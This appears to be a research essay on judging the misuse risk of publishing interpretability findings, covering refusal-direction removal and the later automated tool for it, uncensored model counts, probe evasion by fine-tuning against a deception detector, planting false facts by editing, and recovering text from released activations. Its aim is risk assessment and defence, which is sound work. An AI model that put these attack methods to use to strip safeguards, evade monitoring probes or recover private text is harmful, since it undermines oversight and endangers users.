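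Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether an attacker would have acquired the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it herself or by getting it from another attacker. They call this counterfactual possession. A publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

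A paper that identifies the layer where a model recognises dangerous requests would help some people more than others. A well-funded government laboratory could find the layer itself in a week, so the paper would save it only that week. Someone who has only used a chatbot through a website couldn't do anything with a layer number. The paper might help a good deal more if the reader were a programmer who has run open-weight models at home and can follow a tutorial. Who benefits most also depends on what researchers release. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, scientific insight helps capable actors who couldn't have reached it themselves, code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

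Defenders of the premise reply that a text-only paper gives few people an ability they lacked. A user has to read the paper, write the code, run it on the right model and make it work, and most people who can do all this can also follow a fine-tuning guide. This is a good reply, but it depends more on easier methods existing than on the model being available. It also weakens with every script released alongside the paper.

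Franco and colleagues correctly note that ACC++ can't be run on a model without access to its internals, but findings from open-weight models can also apply to closed ones. Suppose researchers trace a circuit in an open-weight model and discover that an odd phrasing makes the model ignore part of its instructions. If a closed model responds the same way, an attacker can exploit it just by typing a prompt. Researchers who find something like this can't rely on the need for white-box access to prevent misuse, and should test the phrasing on closed models or warn their developers.

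### "The study gives the model no new ability"

If the weights haven't changed, neither has the model, but the risk of misuse depends on what a person can do with the model. A model may have knowledge that it was trained to withhold, as in the case of refusals, or that ordinary prompts seldom bring out. A finding that helps someone reach this knowledge gives them an ability they lacked, even if the weights don't change.

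Defensive findings can also help attackers, who can sometimes use the design of a detection system to avoid detection, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out. Their example is Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built in 2019 to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers kept only the Grover articles that passed their detector, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A probe that detects deception has a similar weakness. If a paper gives the probe's layer and training examples, someone fine-tuning a model can test each version against the probe and keep one that passes.

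Most interpretability findings are far less useful to an attacker. Franco and colleagues traced how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". They found that one attention head in GPT-2 small, which helps carry the right name to the end of the sentence, receives quite different signals depending on which of the two names comes first. This is a real discovery about how the model works, but it would not help a criminal. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "sufficiency" for how much of what an attacker needs is in a publication, and this one contains practically none of it.

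Even a finding that bears on a safeguard usually requires further work before an attacker could use it. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuit that ACC++ finds for a sentence of this kind averages 87 components and 215 connections. Franco and colleagues had a language model label the signals, and 31% of the labels in Gemma passed their statistical test, compared with 63% in the much smaller GPT-2 small. An attacker would have to work out which connections matter and which labels to trust.

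So this premise holds for the typical paper, but the frozen weights aren't what makes it hold. An author can support it by describing what a person would still have to find out before she could do harm. (Whether findings help developers build more capable models in general is a different question, and "no new ability" doesn't answer it.)

### "Anyone who wants to misuse the model has easier ways"

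The evidence for this is strong where misuse means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In tests cited in the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. Getting past safeguards is easier still with open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks during the tests, AISI's staff got past the refusals by trying again a few times, without needing to alter any weights.

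For such a model, an interpretability finding that offers a more elegant way to remove refusals is close to the saturated case in the table, where ΔR is 0.001.

But an easier method makes a finding redundant only for people who would use it. AI companies sometimes defend weaker safeguards on the grounds that a competitor's riskier model is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for weaker safeguards to add no risk of misuse. Bad actors would have to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

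The same conditions apply to methods of attack. A person may not know that fine-tuning removes safeguards, or may lack the data and the hardware. The methods may also work better in combination. For example, if a paper shows that a safeguard depends on three layers out of forty, someone could fine-tune only those three and perhaps pay much less. If a finding leads to a simpler attack than the existing ones, it may also bring in people who would otherwise never have tried. The table lists this case as the easier method, with a ΔR of 0.195.

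The reply is mostly convincing for analysis-only papers. Their methods tend to be harder to use than fine-tuning, even when they need little computation. ACC++ takes five to ten seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small on a computer without a graphics card, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on a data-centre graphics card, but interpreting the result requires training and patience. An attacker wants a model that complies, and guides to getting one by fine-tuning are easy to find, so she has little reason to start by mapping circuits.

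This premise could still become false if safeguards improve. If developers learn to train open-weight models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning, the usual attacks might succeed 30% of the time instead of 95%. A paper explaining how to get around the new safeguards would then add far more to what attackers can already do than it would today. An author who cites easier attacks should name them and say which models they work on, because the claim depends on those attacks continuing to work.

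### "Defenders gain at least as much as attackers"

The premise about defenders has the least evidence, and it is the one researchers are most inclined to believe, because most of them do this work to make models safer.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Many critics of the delay borrowed an argument from computer security, that flaws should be published because attackers will find them anyway and defenders need to know about them. This argument often works for software because the vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone.

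It works less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. That would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world, so burglars could use the method long before landlords could protect their buildings against it, if they ever did.

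Shevlane and Dafoe conclude from comparisons like these that defenders benefit from publication only if they learn something they wouldn't have found out anyway, a solution exists, someone works on it, and it can spread at a reasonable cost. They argue that AI research often fails to meet the later conditions because its misuse exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They count only effects on security, not the other benefits of open science, which they think are considerable.

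Open-weight models are more like the locks than the software, because a developer who learns of a weakness can fix it in the next version but can't update the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker can use the finding before the fixed version is released, and can keep using it afterward on old versions, which remain available.

An interpretability paper, however, is very different from a text generator. It usually contains no attack, and defenders can use it in several ways. Franco and colleagues mention auditing, debugging and finding out why a model fails on some phrasings of a question but not others. Developers employ people to read such papers, and few fraudsters do. These are sensible reasons to expect a net benefit, though large developers may also be the most likely to make the discovery themselves, in which case they would gain less from publication. Franco and colleagues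 also warn defenders not to treat their automatic labels as established fact.

Nobody seems to have measured this balance for interpretability, and it would be hard to do. But authors often don't need the premise. If a study gives attackers practically nothing, ΔR is close to zero before anyone subtracts the benefit to defenders, so the judgement of low risk stands even if defenders gain nothing. Authors need the premise only when a paper does help attackers. In the easier-method case, defenders would have to prevent as much harm as 1,950 successful attacks cause just to offset the harm from the paper. Showing that they would do so takes better evidence than the general usefulness of understanding models.

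### Many small additions

Even if all four premises hold for every paper, the papers together can do harm. The unreliable attack in the table has 1,000 attempts and a success rate of 0.30. If thirteen successive papers each raise that rate by five percentage points, each has a ΔR of 0.005 and can accurately claim to add only a little to the existing literature. Together they raise the success rate to 0.95, for a total ΔR of 0.065. No single paper reports that total, because each measures only the increase over the papers before it.

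Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and disregard two common excuses: that someone else would soon publish the result, and that it adds little to existing work.

Assessing a paper's marginal risk and assessing the whole field often lead to the same conclusion. If a paper contains only what is already in textbooks, a rule allowing everyone to publish such papers does no harm either. The two approaches disagree about the thirteen papers, where considering the whole field seems the better guide, at least when the increments build towards the same attack. Circuit studies of small public models look low risk by this test, since a field full of papers on how GPT-2 small tracks names would hardly be dangerous. The test is less reassuring for a series of papers that make one safeguard progressively easier to remove.

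AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They worry that such comparisons let the least careful company set the standard for the others, or let many small relaxations add up unnoticed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these frameworks and gave those that allowed such comparisons a lower score for their definition of acceptable risk.

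Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Against the second baseline, each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that measuring against existing models could easily let overall risk grow exponentially, and calls the practice a slippery slope for open-weight releases in particular.

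*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the objection more bluntly and compares AI developers to a careless virus laboratory. Calculating marginal risk can indeed produce strange results. In an example close to one in the comments, if three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance is still 96%, so each can truthfully say that its own work adds only about three percentage points.

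Comparing risk with a baseline isn't unusual. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, mention a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. They are troubled that AI developers choose different baselines and that these baselines shift. Other industries also set absolute limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

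Nobody could set such a limit for a paper about attention heads, but authors can take the simpler step of dating their baseline. Readers can later check a claim such as "Our method adds little to the fine-tuning attacks known in early 2024." If the claim refers only to "existing attacks", it becomes easier to satisfy every year as more attacks become known.

### When a low-risk judgement expires

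The formula treats h, the harm from one success, as a constant, but h depends on the model, and people will apply old findings to new models. *CENTRY* makes the general point that a model's risk can change with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of use.

Kapoor and colleagues' February 2024 judgement about software flaws is a useful example because they stated its assumptions. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. At the time, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws.

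Since then, open-weight models have become much better at hacking. AISI compared two of the strongest with closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

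One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model up to about step 11 and then stalled, so it is far from completing the attack. The simulated network also had no active defenders. But attempts have become cheap. A full run cost roughly $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Low prices affect N as well as h, since people can afford to try more often.

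Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since overtaken GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but remained well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits.

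How far open models will catch up is uncertain. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a more worrying estimate from a senior AISI official, that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Defenders still get earlier access to the strongest models, and none of this shows that attackers have overtaken them. But the better access assumed in 2024 is now a lead of several months, at least in cybersecurity. AISI tested only cybersecurity, so its results don't show how much more harm an open model could do in, say, biology.

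The risk of an interpretability finding depends heavily on whether the finding is tied to one model. A fact about a particular attention head in GPT-2 small will never be more dangerous than GPT-2 small itself, but people can apply a general method for locating safeguards to every open-weight model that follows. Suppose a paper describing such a method had an estimated ΔR of 0.015 when the best open models could do only modest harm. If a later model does ten times the harm per success, the same paper's ΔR becomes 0.15, and nobody can withdraw the method from the people who have read it. The true increase may be smaller, because attackers might have learned the same thing elsewhere by then, which would also raise N0·p0.

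Authors usually submit to NeurIPS in May and present in December. Open-weight models take about that long to match the hacking skills of leading closed models, so a checklist answer that was accurate at submission may describe an older generation of models by the time the paper appears.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation of an open-weight model, because a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow. Its example is better reasoning, which makes misuse more feasible if the model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks. Researchers could do the same in their papers with little effort by stating which models and date their low-risk judgment covers, and what development would make them reconsider it. For a general method of locating safeguards, that development might be the first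 open-weight model whose safeguards survive fine-tuning.

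## Findings that were turned into tools for misuse

Many authors judge their work low risk because anyone who wants to misuse a model has easier ways to do it. Refusals are a hard test of that argument because researchers have explained in some detail how chat models represent them, many people want to remove them, and several teams have collected data on what followed.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how chat models represent refusal. Their finding also made it possible to remove refusals from open-weight models using little compute.

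This study was not analysis-only by the strict definition, since the team altered weights and published code. But it started from an ordinary interpretability question, and a skilled reader could probably have worked out the method from the explanation without the code.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" noted that people already knew how to remove safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning. Its own method was simpler and cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The paper granted that the method "marginally lowers the bar", but expressed the belief that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models". It also argued that policymakers should know how fragile the safeguards were, because misuse of later models could do much more harm than misuse of the models available at the time, which might do little.

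The authors were right that fine-tuning can remove a model's protections cheaply. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites one team that stripped most protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Anyone able to run a model of that size can usually afford $200, so the lower price hardly matters. The saving in effort matters more because it affects how many people try, but the authors' statement includes no estimate of that effect.

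### Modified models in circulation

Sokhansanj made one of the first large counts of open-weight models with weakened safeguards by searching Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for telltale words in models' names, tags and descriptions. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (usually one model each) from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

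Sokhansanj's results are good evidence that the modifications work on models people share. For plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from nearly zero to more than 75%. A language model graded whether each response complied, but its grades matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of the 300 responses that were also graded by hand.

The headline numbers have limitations, though. Besides "uncensored", the keywords include "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which will catch some models whose makers weren't trying to remove safeguards. Some prompts, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, are unsafe only under Chinese rules. Partial compliance counts as compliance. The 20 models aren't a random sample, because the selection favoured large and recent ones.

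Download counts don't show how many people use modified models, let alone how many people those models harm. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a fresh server may download the same model again. The repositories had about 43 million downloads in total, while a single popular unmodified model had 38.4 million. Repositories from five accounts received 60.6% of the 43 million, and those from the top 20 accounts received 85.8%.

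The biggest gap in the case against interpretability research is that Sokhansanj pools several ways of modifying a model and doesn't report the share modified with the method that came out of the refusal study. Fifteen of the 20 tested models have that method's label in their names, but this doesn't establish the method's share of the 8,608, and the makers of some of the fifteen had also fine-tuned them. The most compliant model was a merge, which combines the weights of several models.

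Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used the family relations between models and datasets to identify 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. They attribute 548 of these, just under 5%, to the interpretability-based method. But most of the total consists of compressed copies, which people make so that a model will run on an ordinary computer, and the study classifies these as compressed regardless of how the original model lost its refusals. Without these copies, the interpretability-based method accounts for about 19%, compared with roughly 55% for training and fine-tuning.

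Lin and colleagues also tested twelve models for each method on 55 harmful prompts. The fine-tuned models answered 78% of the prompts without refusing, and the models made with the interpretability-based method answered 68%. The two groups started from different original models, so the results don't show which method is stronger, but they do suggest that the interpretability-based method gave people little they couldn't already get by fine-tuning. The authors' judgement therefore looks fairly good up to the middle of 2025.

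### Automation

In late 2025, someone outside the original team released a free program that applies the method automatically. Before then, users needed some understanding of a model's internals. The program reduced the work to a single command, according to the security firm 10a Labs in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

10a Labs tracked Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original modified models, not counting compressed copies. The new program produced none of the models published in October 2025, 132 of those published in November (more than half of that month's total), and 54% of those published in early 2026. Monthly production of original models rose from about 89 before the program's release to about 338 after it.

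The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 before the program to more than 1,055 by the end, according to 10a Labs. The average number of new producers per month rose from about 29 to about 92. The program's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About half published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who fine-tuned.

| Count | Data up to | What it covers | Share made with the interpretability-based method |
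|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 uncensored models, mostly compressed copies | Just under 5%, or about 19% without the copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories found by keyword | No figure |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 original modified models | At least 54% in early 2026, from one program alone |

The three counts use different definitions, so the last column can't be read as a smooth trend. The program also didn't cause all of the growth. If it made 54% of 338 models a month, other methods made about 155, which is itself well above the earlier total of 89. Without the program, some of its users would presumably have fine-tuned a model instead.

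The additional models also didn't clearly lead to more use. 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that run on modified models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the program was released. 10a Labs links the acceleration to software that made models easier to download and run. Developers apparently already had enough modified models and were waiting for ones that were easier to use. The data end about four months after the program's release, so a later effect is possible.

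The models that the program's users upload are also hard to withdraw, because other people make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each one and post them from other accounts and on other sites. Those copies stay up even if Hugging Face deletes the original.

### Criminal use

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications it found (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had looked at 229 applications on GitHub and judged only 14 (about 6%) to be tailored to malicious services, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling. The samples differ in date and size, but much of the gap probably comes from the teams' different criteria for calling an application malicious.

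Commercial services show more clearly what customers pay for. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 websites ran on uncensored models. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of them, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of this is legal adult entertainment, but one role-play service with more than 14,000 active users reportedly supplied prompts associated with child sexual abuse.

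On three underground forums, the same team found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Most advertised finished products. In the others, experienced users taught beginners to build their own substitute for a paid criminal chatbot. The listings are direct evidence that criminals are interested, but they don't show how many people bought the products or whether the products worked.

None of this evidence shows which methods criminals used to get models that comply, and some of it suggests a source other than the refusal study. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, reportedly ran on GPT-J-6B, an old open model that has been on Hugging Face since at least March 2022 and never learned to refuse. For a criminal who can make do with a weak model, choosing one without safeguards is easier than removing them from a better one. Removing safeguards becomes more attractive as the gap in capability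 between models with and without them grows.

### How two later papers justify publication

Researchers have kept studying refusal, and two papers from 2026 defend their publication on quite different grounds.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how steering that switches refusals on or off works inside three small open models. They found that roughly a tenth of the internal connections they considered carry most of the effect. In their ethics statement, they admit that the analysis "may provide a path to jailbreaking LLMs more effectively". They think the benefits outweigh this risk because people can already get past refusals with clever prompts, without the access to a model's internals that steering requires. They also hope their explanation will help others build stronger defences.

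Franco and colleagues made the same point about access for ACC++. That point offers no reassurance about open-weight models, which are the ones people use this kind of method on. Cheng and colleagues could have made the stronger argument that a more precise account of how steering works would add very little, because by 2026 anyone who wanted an open-weight model without refusals could download one of thousands.

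Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests too vague to answer. They found that models represent these differently, but strengthening any one of the representations makes a model refuse more of everything. They too acknowledge that people could misuse such techniques, and write that they reduce the risk by "focusing on analysis rather than deployment", using established safety benchmarks, and stressing how crude and brittle the interventions are.

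Joad and colleagues didn't deploy anything, but readers could still misuse their results. They report a variant that removes a broader range of refusals than the others they tried, and it would be just as useful to an attacker whatever the researchers intended. Arditi and colleagues didn't deploy anything either, yet their 2024 finding led to attacks. Joad and colleagues mention these attacks elsewhere in their paper but don't consider them when assessing their own risk.

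The first statement is easier to check than the second because it names the alternative that attackers have, and a reader can test whether clever prompts still work on current models. The second, a promise to focus on analysis, gives the reader nothing comparable to test. Both papers probably do add little risk because the bypass they might improve is already free and easy to use, though neither paper gives this reason.

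### Planting false facts

Knowledge editing, such as changing a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, raises a similar problem, except that the people harmed are the model's users. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the real developer's. The model answered other questions much as before. The company did this as a warning, and the false answer was harmless, but someone could do the same with the dosage of a medicine.

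Someone who removes a model's refusals usually wants to use the model or share it with people who know what they are getting, whereas someone who plants a false fact needs other people to trust the altered copy. There are easier ways to spread falsehoods, since any chatbot will help write a misleading article, and fine-tuning can also teach a model something false. But an edit that leaves everything else intact is harder for users to notice, so better methods for correcting one fact without side effects also make this kind of deception more effective.

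No one knows how often this happens. Lin and colleagues, Sokhansanj and 10a Labs all counted models with missing safeguards, which their makers tend to advertise. Someone who plants a falsehood in a model has good reason to hide it, so a keyword search would find nothing. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is small.

### What defenders gained

Both lines of research have helped defenders. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a scanner that inspects a model's activations for signs that somebody has tampered with its safety training. The scanner is free and comes with reference measurements for popular models. A company could run it on a model downloaded from a stranger before offering that model to customers.

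It could also help model hosts. Lin and colleagues found that only about 17% of the uncensored models they identified carried a warning label on Hugging Face, which at the time relied on user reports to find content that broke its rules. Automatic scanning might raise that share considerably. Scanning by hosts would not affect copies on people's own computers, and a person who wants a model without refusals has no reason to scan it.

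Developers have also used the work on refusals to make models better at refusing. Cheng and colleagues point to later studies that reduced false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The researchers published the 2024 study partly to warn that refusal training offers little protection once a model's weights are public.

That warning has not yet led to a fix. Most of the modified models that Sokhansanj tested are based on originals released after the refusal study or shortly before it, and people could still remove their refusals. Sokhansanj noticed that people were modifying fewer models from Microsoft's Phi family, and suggests that its safeguards may be harder to remove, but didn't test this. If developers find a robust form of safety training, the research on refusals will deserve part of the credit, and the balance would look much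 better for defenders.

The most reliable defence against planted facts predates this research. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the genuine file, and users can check that their download matches it. This catches every kind of tampering, as long as users remember to check and get the fingerprint from a trustworthy source. Knowledge editing research contributed to this defence mainly by giving people a reason to use it. It also lets developers and users in general correct a model with little compute.

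### Other means and easier means

The two cases weaken the premise about easier means but don't refute it. Arditi and colleagues showed that other means existed, but they could not show that any were easier, because by their own account their method was the easier one. Authors often treat these two claims as one, but an easier method can still attract new people when a harder alternative exists.

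The later program supports this. It removed refusals about as thoroughly as people already could, but new producers appeared roughly three times as fast. Nearly all of the marginal risk therefore came from an increase in the number of attempts.

It is unclear whether the method caused much harm. Applications were growing before the program existed, criminals already had models that never refused, and nobody has traced a particular crime to the method. The paper's claim that it didn't substantially change the risk from open models may still prove correct, but the evidence comes mostly from counts other people made afterwards, and it covers models weaker than today's.

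An author can ask whether a competent programmer could turn the finding into a tool that people can use without understanding the finding. This is more useful than asking whether alternatives exist. Someone did build such a tool from the refusal finding, though not until well over a year later.

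## Data and files released with a study or after it

Authors fill in a conference checklist when they submit a paper, but many release more material later, such as code after reviewing ends, a dataset when a colleague asks for it, or a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) once someone has tidied it up. A judgement of low risk covers only what the authors planned to release when they made it, so a judgement about a paper's text and charts doesn't cover files they add months later.

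The possible uses of an old file also change. A researcher who published activations in 2019 could reasonably have believed that they were useful only for further research. By 2025, other researchers were recovering the original text from such files.

### Turning activations back into text

A file of activations is a table of decimal numbers, with one row per token, and it looks meaningless. Some system designers have relied on this. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes setups in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends only the activations to a server, on the assumption that this keeps the user's words private.

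Strong evidence against this theory came from text embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers that summarises a passage, which search engines use to find similar passages. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding. They then embedded the guess, compared the result with the target embedding, and had another trained model correct the text, repeating this for up to 50 rounds. This recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word, while the first guess alone almost never did. An attacker needs to be able to embed her own texts, but doesn't need the embedding model's weights.

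Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, the method recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. Exact-match rates understate how much information leaks, however. On hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted fake names, Morris and colleagues recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-small and recovered 47% of short health-related instructions, ignoring capitals and spacing.

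Developers train an embedding model to summarise, whereas a chat model's activations only have to help it predict the next token, so one might expect them to lose more of the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that they lose nothing. A model is injective if different prompts always produce different activations. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the final activation at the last token when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two activations is

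d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide if d(θ) = 0. For standard transformers, d is a very smooth function of the weights (mathematicians call it real-analytic). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which d is not zero, which rules out "everywhere". Training starts from random weights, and they prove that ordinary gradient descent never moves the weights onto the thin set.

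Computers round numbers, so the team also checked for collisions directly. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found none.

Their attack, SIPIT, works because a transformer's activation at any position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The attacker starts at the first position and runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the list of numbers in the file. She fixes that token, moves to the second position, and repeats. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tries. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt on average, and using gradients to choose promising candidates first cut that to 28 seconds. The researchers recovered all 100 test prompts perfectly, including ten made of random tokens.

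They also tried two larger models whose weights they had compressed to 4 bits, and again recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts. Llama-3.1-8B took about nine minutes per prompt. At that rate, a million tokens would take one graphics card nearly two years, but a 200-token message would take only about three hours, which is practical for a thief who wants a few particular messages.

Słowikowski and Majewski ran the released SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts in GPT-2 small and recovered all of them. Their own method was slower and made some mistakes, mostly on words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose token embeddings lie close together. It recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that a randomly generated password may be easier to recover than ordinary prose. An attacker can also tell whether the recovery has succeeded, because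 a wrong token makes the recomputed activations clearly differ from those in the file. The experiments covered only short English prompts in GPT-2 small and did not test any defences.

For longer texts, the best evidence comes from Dong, Meng and colleagues' *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025). Their attack adjusts a set of artificial token vectors until the model produces the target activations, then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. They applied it to the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, where researchers often place probes. They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that are recovered. A medical prompt of 4,112 tokens scored 87, and with the best settings the long prompts in a mental-health dataset averaged about 98. None of these prompts was recovered perfectly, but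 the errors were often as small as "boyfriend" for "friend". With a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, they recovered 64% of the long prompts in one dataset word for word.

The attack is weaker without the weights. Dong and colleagues used about 9,500 general prompts of their own to train a separate model to translate activations into text. The model reached an F1 of 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens, but failed to produce meaningful text for coding prompts, which looked too different from its training data.

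Most interpretability studies use open-weight models, and careful authors document which model and layer their activations came from. Anyone who downloads the file can therefore download everything else the attack requires. The model's public availability makes the release more dangerous here, although authors often cite it as a reason for low risk.

### What a single activation gives away

SIPIT needs the activation at every token of the text, but many probing studies save only the last one. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last activation is also unique to its prompt. They leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work, and such a method may not exist for long texts.

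In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze small language models and trained a decoder to regenerate 512-token texts from the last token's final activation. The decoder got about 5% of the tokens right, hardly better than the 4.7% it got with an untrained model. An activation of that size can hold much more. When Badger trained models specifically to retain their input, he recovered more than 95% of the tokens in 256-token texts. Training a model to predict the next token does little to make it store the whole text in one activation.

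These findings are compatible with the proof, because an activation can be unique to one document even if nobody can reconstruct the document from it. But someone who already has a document can run it through the model and check whether its last activation is in a published file. That could matter if, say, the file covers letters from patients at one clinic and being in it reveals a diagnosis.

| What the file holds | Text recovered | What the attacker needs |
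|---|---|---|
| Activations at every token, GPT-2 small, 20-token prompts (Nikolaou and colleagues) | All of it | The model's weights |
| Activations at every token, middle layer of Llama-3-8B, one prompt of 4,112 tokens (Dong and colleagues) | Most of it (F1 of 87) | The model's weights |
| Activations at every token, middle layer, prompts of about 1,000 tokens (Dong and colleagues) | Most of it (F1 of 82), if the attacker has similar text to train on | Activations for prompts of her own |
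| One embedding of a 32-token passage (Morris and colleagues) | 92% of passages exactly | The ability to embed her own texts |
| One last-token activation from a 512-token text, small models (Badger) | About 5% of tokens | The model and a trained decoder |

The last two rows are consistent because the embedding comes from a model trained to summarise passages, and the passages are much shorter. Badger's result doesn't show that the last activation of a ten-word message is safe to publish.

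### File size and attempts at protection

Many researchers never upload activations simply because the files are so big. Llama-3-8B computes 4,096 numbers per token in each layer. At 2 bytes per number, the activations for a million tokens take up about 8.2 GB for one layer and 262 GB for all 32, while the text itself would take up around 4 MB.

Small samples of activations are easy to share. Suppose the researcher with the French probe saves one activation for each of her 2,000 sentences. On Llama-3-8B, her file is about 16 MB, small enough to email. If she saves an activation for every token instead, at 20 tokens per sentence, the file grows to 328 MB. That is still easy to share, and saving every token moves her from the bottom of the table to the top.

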